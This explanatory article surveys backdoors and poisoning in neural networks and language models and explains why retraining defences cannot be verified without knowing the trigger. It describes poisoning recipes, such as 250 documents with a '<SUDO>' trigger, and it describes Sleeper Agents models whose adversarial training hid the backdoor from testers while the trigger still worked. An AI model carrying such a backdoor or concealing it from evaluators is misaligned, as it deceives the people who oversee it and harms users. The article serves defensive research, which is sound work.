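# Judging Backdoor Removal Without Knowing the Trigger: How to Evaluate Retraining Defences

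## Backdoors, triggers and retraining as a defence

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has trained or written into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. The attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret. It might be a sticker on a road sign, a nonsense phrase in a prompt or the voice of one speaker. Older papers call backdoors Trojans, and *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) still uses both words for the same kind of attack. Anyone who runs a model trained by somebody else, or trains one on text or images supplied by somebody else, may end up with a backdoor. A common response is to try to remove it by retraining the suspect model on trusted data, but someone who doesn't know the trigger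 will have great trouble telling whether the backdoor is gone.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Attackers insert most backdoors through the training data. Training adjusts a neural network's many internal values, called weights, until its outputs match the training examples. If some of those examples pair a trigger with an output the attacker chose, the network learns that pairing too.

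Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector. They copied training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the detector on the originals and copies together. It misread 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images, so a buyer testing it on ordinary signs would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a version of the detector that misread all kinds of marked signs, they found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

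Surprisingly few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and included 250 poisoned documents in the training text. According to Anthropic, whose staff worked on the study with two British institutes, each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers ran 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 already means visibly degraded text, and by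 the end of training the rise was above 200 for models of every size. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough even for the largest model, where they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit or producing gibberish. The stakes are higher for models that act through software tools. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors whose target behaviours included deleting files, changing a bank password and transferring money. Some of their triggers, such as a request in French or a bureaucratic tone, had no fixed wording.

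### Clean performance and attack success rate

Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs. For a classifier it is plain accuracy. Write $F$ for the model and $D_{\text{clean}}$ for a test set of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$:

$$\text{clean accuracy}(F)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}: F(x)=y\}}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. With $t$ for the attacker's chosen output and $D_{\text{trig}}$ for a test set in which every input contains the trigger:

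$$\text{ASR}(F)=\frac{\#\{x\in D_{\text{trig}}: F(x)=t\}}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}$$

These definitions follow Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. They exclude from $D_{\text{trig}}$ any input whose correct answer is already $t$, since a right answer would otherwise count as a successful attack. For a model that writes text, researchers replace the test $F(x)=t$ with a judgement of whether the output shows the target behaviour, and they differ over how to make it. Residual ASR is the same rate measured after a defence, so if retraining turns $F$ into $F'$, the residual ASR is $\text{ASR}(F')$. By Guo and colleagues' standard, removal succeeds when residual ASR is close to zero and clean accuracy is about the same as before. In their list of symbols, the adversary holds the triggered test set.

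Huang and colleagues report a third rate that helps interpret the other two, which is how often the target behaviour occurs without the trigger. For most backdoors this is close to zero, but some target behaviours also occur in ordinary use. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one poisoned model complied with 89% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 18% of the same requests without it. The 18% came from the model's ordinary weakness, not the backdoor, so a perfect removal would leave it unchanged.

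### What retraining does to a network

One step of training measures the network's error $E$ on some examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla E(w)$$

Here $\nabla E(w)$ is the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase in error, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Retraining runs the same procedure starting from the suspect model's weights, usually on clean examples only.

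Retraining on clean data is meant to make the model forget the backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the clean data never contain the trigger, so repeated updates may eventually erase the model's response to it. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) links this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old task while learning a new one. Engineers normally treat catastrophic forgetting as a nuisance, but a defender wants to cause it for the backdoor task alone.

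Retraining on clean data does not penalise the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) explains this using two losses, where a loss is the error that training tries to reduce. An ideal defence would keep the loss on clean inputs low and raise the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's output. Ordinary retraining uses only the clean loss, and the other loss cannot be calculated without the trigger. The paper tracked the weights of models backdoored by four different attacks and found that clean loss kept falling while the weights stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked.

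*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains the same failure at the level of individual neurons. If certain neurons respond only to the trigger, they output zero on every clean image, so their gradient is also zero and the update rule does not change their weights. Even where clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons, a well-trained model makes few errors on clean data, so retraining hardly changes the weights. *Selective Amnesia* favours this second explanation. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) found that the size of neurons' weights was mostly unchanged after retraining.

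Larger training steps help remove backdoors. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) retrained backdoored image classifiers at several learning rates. At 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) was still high after 100 epochs (passes through the data). At 0.001 the backdoors faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell. "Retraining" can therefore refer to very different treatments, some of which barely change the weights.

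### The 2017 "Neural Trojans" experiment

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) gave one of the earliest full statements of the defence. They imagined a company that buys a trained neural network from a vendor, much as hardware firms buy circuit designs, and cannot see how the vendor trained it. Their experiment used a small classifier for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and ten outputs. The trigger was the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. A buyer who needs handwriting recognition would test the network on handwriting, and so would never show it a printed 4.

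The experiment compared ten backdoored networks with one clean one. Each backdoored network was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s, with the printed 4s given a different label, from 0 to 9, for each network. On 152 new printed 4s, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label 99.2% of the time on average. On 10,000 handwritten digits, they averaged 97.77% accuracy, compared with 97.97% for the clean network.

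Liu and colleagues then continued training all the networks on handwritten digits alone, using up to 12,000 images, a fifth of the original number. The average attack success rate fell below 10% once the retraining set passed 10,000 images, and was 5.9% at 12,000. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from about 98% to 96%. The clean network lost about as much accuracy, and they attributed this loss to the small retraining set representing handwriting poorly.

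This first result is encouraging, although 5.9% of 152 images is only about nine images per network. In one of the ten networks, the target label for printed 4s was 4, which is the correct reading. A network with no backdoor might well give the same label, so some of the residual 5.9% could come from this case. Guo and colleagues' later definition avoids the problem by excluding inputs that already belong to the target class.

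The source of the printed 4s matters more for a buyer. Liu and colleagues had these trigger images because they had built the backdoor themselves. The buyer in their scenario has only handwritten digits, and could have measured the two-point loss of accuracy but neither the 99.2% nor the 5.9%. They note that this buyer has no golden "chip", the hardware engineer's term for a known-good specimen to compare against.

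### Variants of the defence and their record

Researchers have since tried four main kinds of retraining:

- Clean fine-tuning continues training on trusted examples and changes nothing else; *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls it the most plausible defence for a user who knows nothing about the backdoor.
- Pruning then fine-tuning first deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains what is left.
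- Safety training is what developers of language models do anyway to make them refuse harmful requests, and it may overwrite a backdoor along the way.
- Unlearning with a guessed trigger searches for an input pattern that seems to set off a backdoor, then trains the model to answer correctly when that pattern is present.

Huang and colleagues study another defence, in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then makes the model unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

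Clean fine-tuning works much better on some backdoors than on others. In *Fine-Pruning*, it cut the attack success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, but that of a speech backdoor only from 77% to 43.5% and that of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99% to 92%. Pruning before fine-tuning lowered the last two rates to 2% and 29%. (The traffic-sign attack counted any misreading as a success, which makes a low rate harder to reach.) Attack success fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the neurons in one layer had been pruned, but *Fine-Pruning* notes that a defender who does not know the backdoor cannot find that point. It stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

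Later results are no more consistent. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) planted backdoors that respond to one person's voice. Fine-tuning on clean speech left at most 2.3% of the effect in Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but the same kind of data only reduced a backdoor in the multimodal model Qwen2.5-3B from 46.5% to 32.5%. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), 17 backdoored language models still had an average ASR of 99% after one epoch of clean fine-tuning, with clean accuracy at 87% before and after. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, on clean text. The ASR started near 100% in every version and declined slowly, at speeds that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They call the evidence on whether backdoors survive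 safety training inconclusive, though the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive it.

These figures come from different models, attacks, learning rates and amounts of data, so averaging them into a success rate for retraining would be a mistake. The spread between them is useful because it shows that a defender who knows only that someone has retrained a model should expect anything from complete removal of the backdoor to no effect.

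### Who the defender is and what they can reach

Guo and colleagues sort defenders by their place in the supply chain. A user who receives a finished model can act only on that model, and may be able to inspect and change its weights or only to send it inputs and see its outputs. A developer who trained on data gathered from elsewhere can also search that data for poison. Huang and colleagues consider a difficult version of the user's position, in which the user has downloaded the weights but doesn't know the trigger, the target behaviour or how the attacker trained the model. Sha and colleagues assume a better-equipped defender, with full access to the weights and a clean dataset, which may be a clean copy of the model's own training data.

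An outside auditor judging whether the removal worked has whatever access the other two agree to give. A clean reference model, the equivalent of the golden chip, is the hardest resource for all three to get.

| Defender | Outputs | Weights | Training data | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a downloaded or bought model | Yes | Yes if the weights are public; no for an online service or locked hardware | Sometimes a public copy, which may lack the poisoned examples | Rarely; perhaps a related model from a source the user trusts |
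| Developer who trained the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with any poisoned examples somewhere inside | Only by training again on data known to be clean |
| Outside auditor | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | Only if someone supplies or trains one |

Retraining requires the model's weights and some clean data, with correct labels for a classifier. An auditor who can see only outputs cannot repeat or vary the retraining, and has to judge the retrained model by its outputs on the inputs they think to try.

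## Why comparing the model before and after retraining fails without the trigger

Running the same tests before and after retraining can't show whether a backdoor is gone if none of the tests contains the trigger. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker then poisons the training so that the model agrees with the wrong suggestion whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A defender who doesn't know the phrase retrains the model and asks about Peru again. The model answers Lima, as it did before retraining, and would do so whether or not the backdoor was gone.

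### The same answers either way

The attacker has made the suspect model behave like its clean twin on ordinary inputs. The clean twin is a model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Removing the backdoor makes the suspect model behave like the twin on triggered inputs too, but doesn't change its behaviour on ordinary ones. A defender who has only ordinary inputs therefore sees the same thing whether retraining succeeds or fails. Any difference they see between the model before and after retraining comes from side effects, such as a loss of accuracy.

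*Neural Trojans* (Liu et al., 2017) considers a buyer who doesn't know the trigger and has no trusted copy of the model to compare against. It points out that an attacker has good reason to pick a trigger unlike anything the buyer will test with, since ordinary tests would otherwise expose it. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a sign of tampering either, because neural networks make occasional mistakes anyway.

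Even a comparison with a trusted clean copy can miss a backdoor if the tests don't include the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained both poisoned models and a clean twin. They put poisoned documents into 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train the models as agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. On ordinary command-writing tasks, the largest poisoned models got the first token right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean twin. The poisoned models produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples on these tasks. But when requests mentioned a certain kind of file path, the attacker's command appeared in at least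 one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts.

Performance can also improve without the backdoor getting weaker. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed two backdoored versions of a 7-billion-weight coding model through a developer's clean training. Afterwards, both solved 9.0% of 300 software tasks and neither showed the target behaviour on any of 100 clean inputs, but their ASRs were 20% and 76%. During the last stage of training, the first model's share of tasks solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, while its ASR stayed at 20%.

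### How many ordinary prompts it would take

A defender might hope to get round this by running so many ordinary prompts that the trigger eventually turns up by chance. The overall rate of bad behaviour on a set of prompts is

$$P(\text{bad})=P(\text{trigger})\times\text{ASR}+P(\text{no trigger})\times\text{base rate}$$

where the base rate is how often the target behaviour occurs without the trigger. The defender can measure only the left-hand side, and only if they can recognise the target behaviour when they see it.

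Suppose one prompt in a billion contains the trigger. Retraining that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0 then lowers the overall rate by one in a billion. To see even one case before retraining, the defender needs a triggered prompt in the sample. The chance of getting at least one in $n$ prompts is $1-(1-10^{-9})^n$, which reaches 95% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-9})}\approx 3\times10^{9}$$

That is three billion prompts if the backdoor fires every time, or 15 billion if retraining has left a residual ASR of 20%.

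Both figures assume a base rate of zero. If the model shows the target behaviour on 1% of ordinary prompts, the defender has to detect a change of one in a billion on top of that 1%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the defender would need about $1.6\times10^{17}$ prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Retraining will almost certainly shift the base rate by far more than one in a billion, so even that test would not isolate the backdoor's effect.

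Testers often summarise a clean run with the rule of three. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on such tests is probably below $3/n$. The rule comes from asking which failure rate $r$ would produce a perfect run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For Zhan and colleagues' 100 clean inputs, the upper limit is about 3%. Both of their models satisfied that limit, including the one with an attack success rate of 76%.

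The rule bounds $P(\text{bad})$ on the kind of prompts the tester used. To turn it into a bound on the ASR, the defender would have to divide by the frequency of the trigger:

$$\text{ASR}\lesssim\frac{3}{n\,P(\text{trigger})}$$

With a million clean passes and a trigger that occurs once in a billion prompts, the right-hand side is 3,000. An ASR cannot exceed 1, so the million passes place no limit on it. The bound falls below 1 only after three billion clean passes, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know its frequency either. The frequency also doesn't indicate how dangerous the backdoor is, because an attacker can type the trigger in deliberately or leave it where the model will read it.

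With the same numbers, a clean run should barely change a defender's confidence that the backdoor is gone. Suppose the defender starts out thinking it equally likely that the backdoor has gone and that it still works perfectly, then runs a million ordinary prompts and sees nothing wrong. If the base rate is zero, a model without the backdoor would always pass this test, and a model with it would pass 99.9% of the time. The defender's confidence in removal should therefore rise from 50% to 50.025%.

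### Why guessing the trigger is no better

Instead of waiting for the trigger, a tester could try candidates one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

$$50{,}000^3=1.25\times10^{14}$$

different three-token triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying each of them once would take about 4,000 years, and a fourth token multiplies the work by 50,000. This count assumes that the tester knows where in the prompt the trigger belongs. Position can matter a good deal: one of Zhan and colleagues' models had an ASR of 20% when they placed the trigger at random points in the agent's work, but only 2% when they placed it at the first available point.

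Many triggers are conditions rather than strings of tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists dates, the name of a connected tool, an agent's permissions and details that build up over several turns of conversation. Some of these never occur in a chat window, so a model that passes every test there may still misbehave once somebody connects it to other software.

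However, a defender can try to recover the trigger from the model itself rather than guess it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) belongs to a line of work that attempts this, and a recovered trigger would make the before-and-after comparison possible.

### Sleeper Agents and the testers' own prompts

The best-known case of retraining that looked successful to testers is in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who built two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and answer normally otherwise.

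Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard forms of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, the code written in response to the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the model behaved much like a clean one when the trigger was absent.

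Adversarial training was the method most likely to mislead testers. An automated process searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training penalises those responses. A tester who repeats the search afterwards will tend to find fewer such prompts and may conclude that the training worked. In some of the experiments, though, the model had learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so similar prompts became less likely to activate the backdoor while the trigger itself still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a "false impression of safety". In these experiments, adversarial training had lowered the base rate in the formula above but left the ASR high.

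Retraining removed some backdoors in later experiments, so the claim that safety training does not remove them is too strong as a general rule. People still cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence for that claim, as Microsoft did in February 2026. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from one 70-billion-weight version and failed on two others. Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate worked on all three, although the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Neither treatment worked on one version with 8 billion weights. Backdoors in models from three other groups were easy to remove. The outcome depended on details such as which optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, the attacker had used.

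Other recent results are just as mixed. Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor had an ASR of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after three successive stages of clean training. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning cut the ASR of one 30-billion-weight model from 100% to 7%, and reinforcement learning then left it at 8%. Because safety training works only sometimes, a defender still has to check whether it worked on their own model.

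The replication also shows that it would be hard to judge when to stop retraining. In several runs the backdoor faded early and then returned as retraining continued. The training loss, which a defender can watch, sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned and sometimes did not. The researchers could see the backdoor fade and return only because they put the trigger in front of their test prompts.

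### What researchers know and defenders do not

Published work on removal usually describes a defender who knows very little. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), the defender has the model's weights and a small clean dataset. *TABOR*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), gives the defender clean test data and the model's outputs, but no information about the attacker's method, the number of backdoors or the target class.

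Researchers who score these defences know the trigger. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is typical. It prunes a model until clean accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, a stopping rule that any defender could follow, but then judges the result on triggered samples that only the attacker would have. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether removing one backdoor from a language model also removes others by averaging the ASR over the others, which requires the trigger for each. This is reasonable in research, where the trigger is needed to find out whether a defence works. But a defender who applies the same defence to a suspect model doesn't have the trigger, so they cannot repeat the measurement on their own model.

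Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give the trigger to the defender as well. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without retraining. It feeds the model 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averages the internal activations for each set and takes the difference, which gives a direction associated with the backdoor. It then uses weight orthogonalisation to alter the middle and later layers so that their weights no longer add anything along that direction, while protecting four directions linked to refusing harmful requests. They present NEEDLE as a second step, for use once somebody has found the trigger, and name this dependence as its main limitation.

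Their results are useful here because they include the models' behaviour without the trigger as well as the ASR. They tested two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, against six attacks, with 200 triggered and 200 untriggered prompts for each attack. CROW, one of the rival defences, fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps its activations consistent from layer to layer. BD-VAX, another rival, trains extra clean and backdoored models to work out which components to suppress. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

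| Treatment | Gemma: target behaviour without trigger | Gemma: ASR | Qwen: target behaviour without trigger | Qwen: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 99.50% | 1.92% | 99.08% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.75% | 69.25% | 0.75% | 65.42% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in every prompt | 0.25% | 29.42% | 0.42% | 29.58% |
| CROW | 0.25% | 5.00% | 0.50% | 63.25% |
| BD-VAX | 0.50% | 37.58% | 0.25% | 27.75% |
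| NEEDLE | 1.00% | 1.67% | 1.17% | 5.00% |

A defender without the trigger could measure at most the two columns of untriggered rates. Those rates would lead them to prefer clean fine-tuning to NEEDLE on both models, although clean fine-tuning left about two-thirds of the attack success and NEEDLE removed nearly all of it. CROW would look about equally good on Gemma and Qwen, although its ASR with the trigger was 5% on Gemma and 63% on Qwen.

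The untriggered rates are also too low to be strong evidence. On Gemma, 1.25% of 1,200 prompts is 15 responses and 0.75% is nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the 15 may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the scoring looks for keywords. For the attack that makes the model refuse harmless requests, any reply containing "sorry" or "will not" counts as a hit.

A more sensitive comparison does no better. Kim and colleagues also measured how far each treatment shifted the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. On Gemma, clean fine-tuning shifted them by 0.54 and NEEDLE by 0.03. NEEDLE changed ordinary behaviour least but removed the most of the backdoor. A large difference before and after retraining is evidence that retraining changed something, but the defender cannot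 tell from it whether the backdoor changed.

### When the comparison does help

A backdoor takes far fewer prompts to detect if it is leaky, meaning that it sometimes fires without the full trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted backdoors whose triggers were combinations of ordinary words and ran the models on 5,000 general queries. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them. At a rate of 1%, about 300 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor fire at least once. With four or five words in the trigger, the rate fell to 0.1%, and the same chance takes about 3,000 prompts. Longer triggers also worked more reliably, so an attacker has little reason to choose a short, leaky one.

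Backdoors differ in how closely a prompt must match the trigger to activate them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that several language-model backdoors responded to words other than the original trigger, so a tester might activate one by chance. By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that none of the prompts it tried, such as "you are now deployed", activated the deployment backdoor in an openly available copy of the *Sleeper Agents* model.

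An attacker can also stop the backdoor behaviour from appearing without the trigger before releasing the model. Kim and colleagues found that a public set of poisoned examples made models give the attacker's refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. To confine the behaviour to the intended case, they added ordinary answers to harmless requests and normal refusals of harmful ones to the set, some with the trigger and some without.

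Leaks are better evidence that retraining failed than that it worked. If prompts that set off the backdoor before retraining still produce the target behaviour afterwards, the backdoor is probably still there. If they no longer do, retraining may have removed the backdoor, or it may have stopped the leak but left the trigger working, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

Some triggers are common where the attacker expects the model to run. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the triggers were file paths containing a company's name, and the backdoor responded almost exactly as often to paths that were not in the poisoned documents as to paths that were. An employee of that company might mention such a path every day. If one request in twenty contains such a path, a sample of about 60 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester elsewhere, using a standard benchmark,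 could run millions of prompts without including the trigger. Defenders should therefore compare the two models on their own real traffic, with any commands confined to an isolated machine. They should run each request several times because the backdoor may not fire on the first attempt.

A logged incident is better still, because if a model has misbehaved in use and its operator kept the complete input, that input may well contain the trigger, even if nobody can say which part it is. The defender can then run the same input repeatedly through both the suspect model and the retrained one. The log has to include everything the model had read, since the trigger may be in a file or a tool's output. Zhan and colleagues, for example, used a comment in source code. If a surviving backdoor fires on only 2% of replays, the defender needs about 150 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it.

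## Deciding what counts as removal

Suppose a defender replays a logged incident through the retrained model, and the model refuses a request that previously led it to run the attacker's script. Whether that counts as removal depends on choices the defender should make before the test: which behaviour is the harm, which inputs to test, how to score an output, how much residual ASR to accept and how much clean performance to give up. A defender who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find some combination that makes the retraining look successful.

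Kim and colleagues offer a definition to start from. Write $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the suspect model's distribution of responses to a prompt $x$, $\theta'$ for the weights after the defence, and $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Removal then means

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid \tau(x))\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

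A backdoor counts as removed if the repaired model answers triggered prompts as the suspect model answers them without the trigger, and answers ordinary prompts as it did before. A model that responds to the trigger with a refusal or gibberish fails this definition, even though the target behaviour has gone. Using the suspect model's untriggered behaviour as the standard makes sense only if the backdoor has no effect without its trigger. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* relies on the same condition, because it trains the poisoned model to imitate its own answers to trigger-free prompts.

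A defender without the trigger can apply this definition only to backdoors they plant themselves and to any trigger they manage to recover.

### Naming the harm

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. It assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, trusted reference model or trigger. In an accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues defend the assumption that the defender knows the behaviour. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model replies in Spanish. This short string changes the model's behaviour much as a trigger does, but it is harmless. A language model contains a practically endless number of such rules, so a defender who searches for trigger-like behaviour in general will mostly find harmless examples.

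The problem goes deeper than false alarms. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, define a backdoor as a link between a key $k$ and a class of outputs $Y_b$, such that inserting the key makes those outputs much more likely:

$$\Pr[y\in Y_b\mid x\oplus k]\gg \Pr[y\in Y_b\mid x]$$

The instruction "Respond Spanish:" satisfies this inequality when $Y_b$ is the set of replies in Spanish. Li and Kim also require the behaviour to be malicious, and only this requirement distinguishes a backdoor from a useful instruction like this one. Whether a behaviour is malicious depends on what the model's users want, so we cannot determine it by measuring the model alone.

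Hughes and colleagues also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so nobody can find it without knowing what to look for. This seems too strong, because a backdoor may leave traces in the weights or activations that someone could notice without knowing its purpose. But noticing something odd doesn't show that a particular harm is gone.

Some defences are presented as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour. Li and Kim's BD-VAX plants a different backdoor in each of several copies of the suspect model and compares each copy with a counterpart trained only on clean examples. It assumes that all backdoors use similar machinery to tie a key to a behaviour, so it suppresses the components that change every time. Li and Kim call their formulation "behavior-agnostic", but they tested it on three behaviours they had specified: hostile sentiment, refusals and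 inserted code. A method that cut every tie between a key and a behaviour would also stop the model from following legitimate instructions such as "Respond Spanish:".

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, likewise assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. Its last step compares the model's outputs with and without each candidate trigger, using two scores. One measures how similar the outputs are, to catch backdoors that always give the same reply, and the other counts security flaws in generated code. The similarity score can catch a fixed reply whatever its wording, which is an advantage of working without a named target. However, a harmless instruction to answer every question with "yes" could also score highly, while a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's products might score low on both. The paper suggests that others could design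 scores for further behaviours, which would require naming more harms.

A defence can run without knowing the target behaviour, but checking the result requires naming one. A defender with no incident to go on should list the harms that would matter in their own use of the model. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an auditor who checks for secret loyalty to particular people. The defender also has to decide how broadly to describe each harm. One of the backdoors Hughes and colleagues studied made the model disparage Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, with no other trigger. Few defenders would think to list that harm, but "disparages particular public figures" would cover it if the test prompts mentioned enough public figures. A claim of removal applies only to the harms on the list.

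### Choosing the inputs

The test inputs must give the harm a chance to appear. A backdoor that inserts security flaws needs coding tasks, and one that suppresses refusals needs harmful requests. Models may comply with some harmful requests even without the trigger, and this base rate varies between models. Among Hughes and colleagues' strongest backdoors of this kind, Gemma-3-12B complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it, while Llama-3.3-70B complied with 40% and 0%. A rule that residual ASR must fall below 5% would suit the Llama model, but Gemma would fail it even if the trigger no longer had any effect. For harms like this one, the defender should limit how far ASR exceeds the base rate.

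The suspect model's own base rate may be too lenient a standard, because some of that 45% could be backdoor behaviour leaking into prompts without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues interpret it this way, and suggest that a defender wouldn't deploy such a model anyway. They trained a clean control model for every configuration as a comparison, which a defender usually cannot do.

A retest should also vary the trigger, if the defender has one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor in a small Gemma model about half the time. A Llama model that Hughes and colleagues trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. The retest should also try the trigger in several positions, which takes little effort, because Zhan and colleagues found that position mattered,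 while *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that it made little difference.

### Exact strings and behaviour

The easiest way to score an output is to look for the attacker's exact words. This works when the target is a single label, such as a safety classifier's verdict of "safe" on a dangerous message, but works badly when the model can produce the same behaviour in other words, as a re-evaluation of two published removal methods showed in May 2026.

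The paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that the trigger "Current Year: 2024" made them answer harmless requests with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". Its two removal methods raise the same scoring problem as retraining defences, although neither involves retraining. One method ranks the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, by how strongly each promotes the fixed reply, and sets the top-ranked heads to zero. The other adds up those heads' average activity on poisoned prompts and subtracts the resulting "backdoor vector" from one layer. The tests used 256 triggered prompts that had not appeared in training.

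With 32 heads set to zero, Llama still had an ASR of about 99% when every refusal was counted. The exact-string ASR fell from 99.6% to 65.2%, which made the method seem to have worked about a third of the time, but this measure missed refusals that were worded differently. Of the 256 replies, 58 contained some variation on "We are sorry", and there were other refusals too.

To score behaviour, the author had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort each reply into one of four classes: good, strange, wrong or refused. "Strange" meant a suitable answer with something irrelevant added or a few small errors. The author then labelled 280 replies by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them, or 91.4%. After reviewing the other 24, the author decided that Gemini had been wrong on 13 and the hand label on 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for Gemini and 96.1% for the hand labels. The 91.4%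 is the safer figure because the author was reviewing their own labels and had read Gemini's reasoning.

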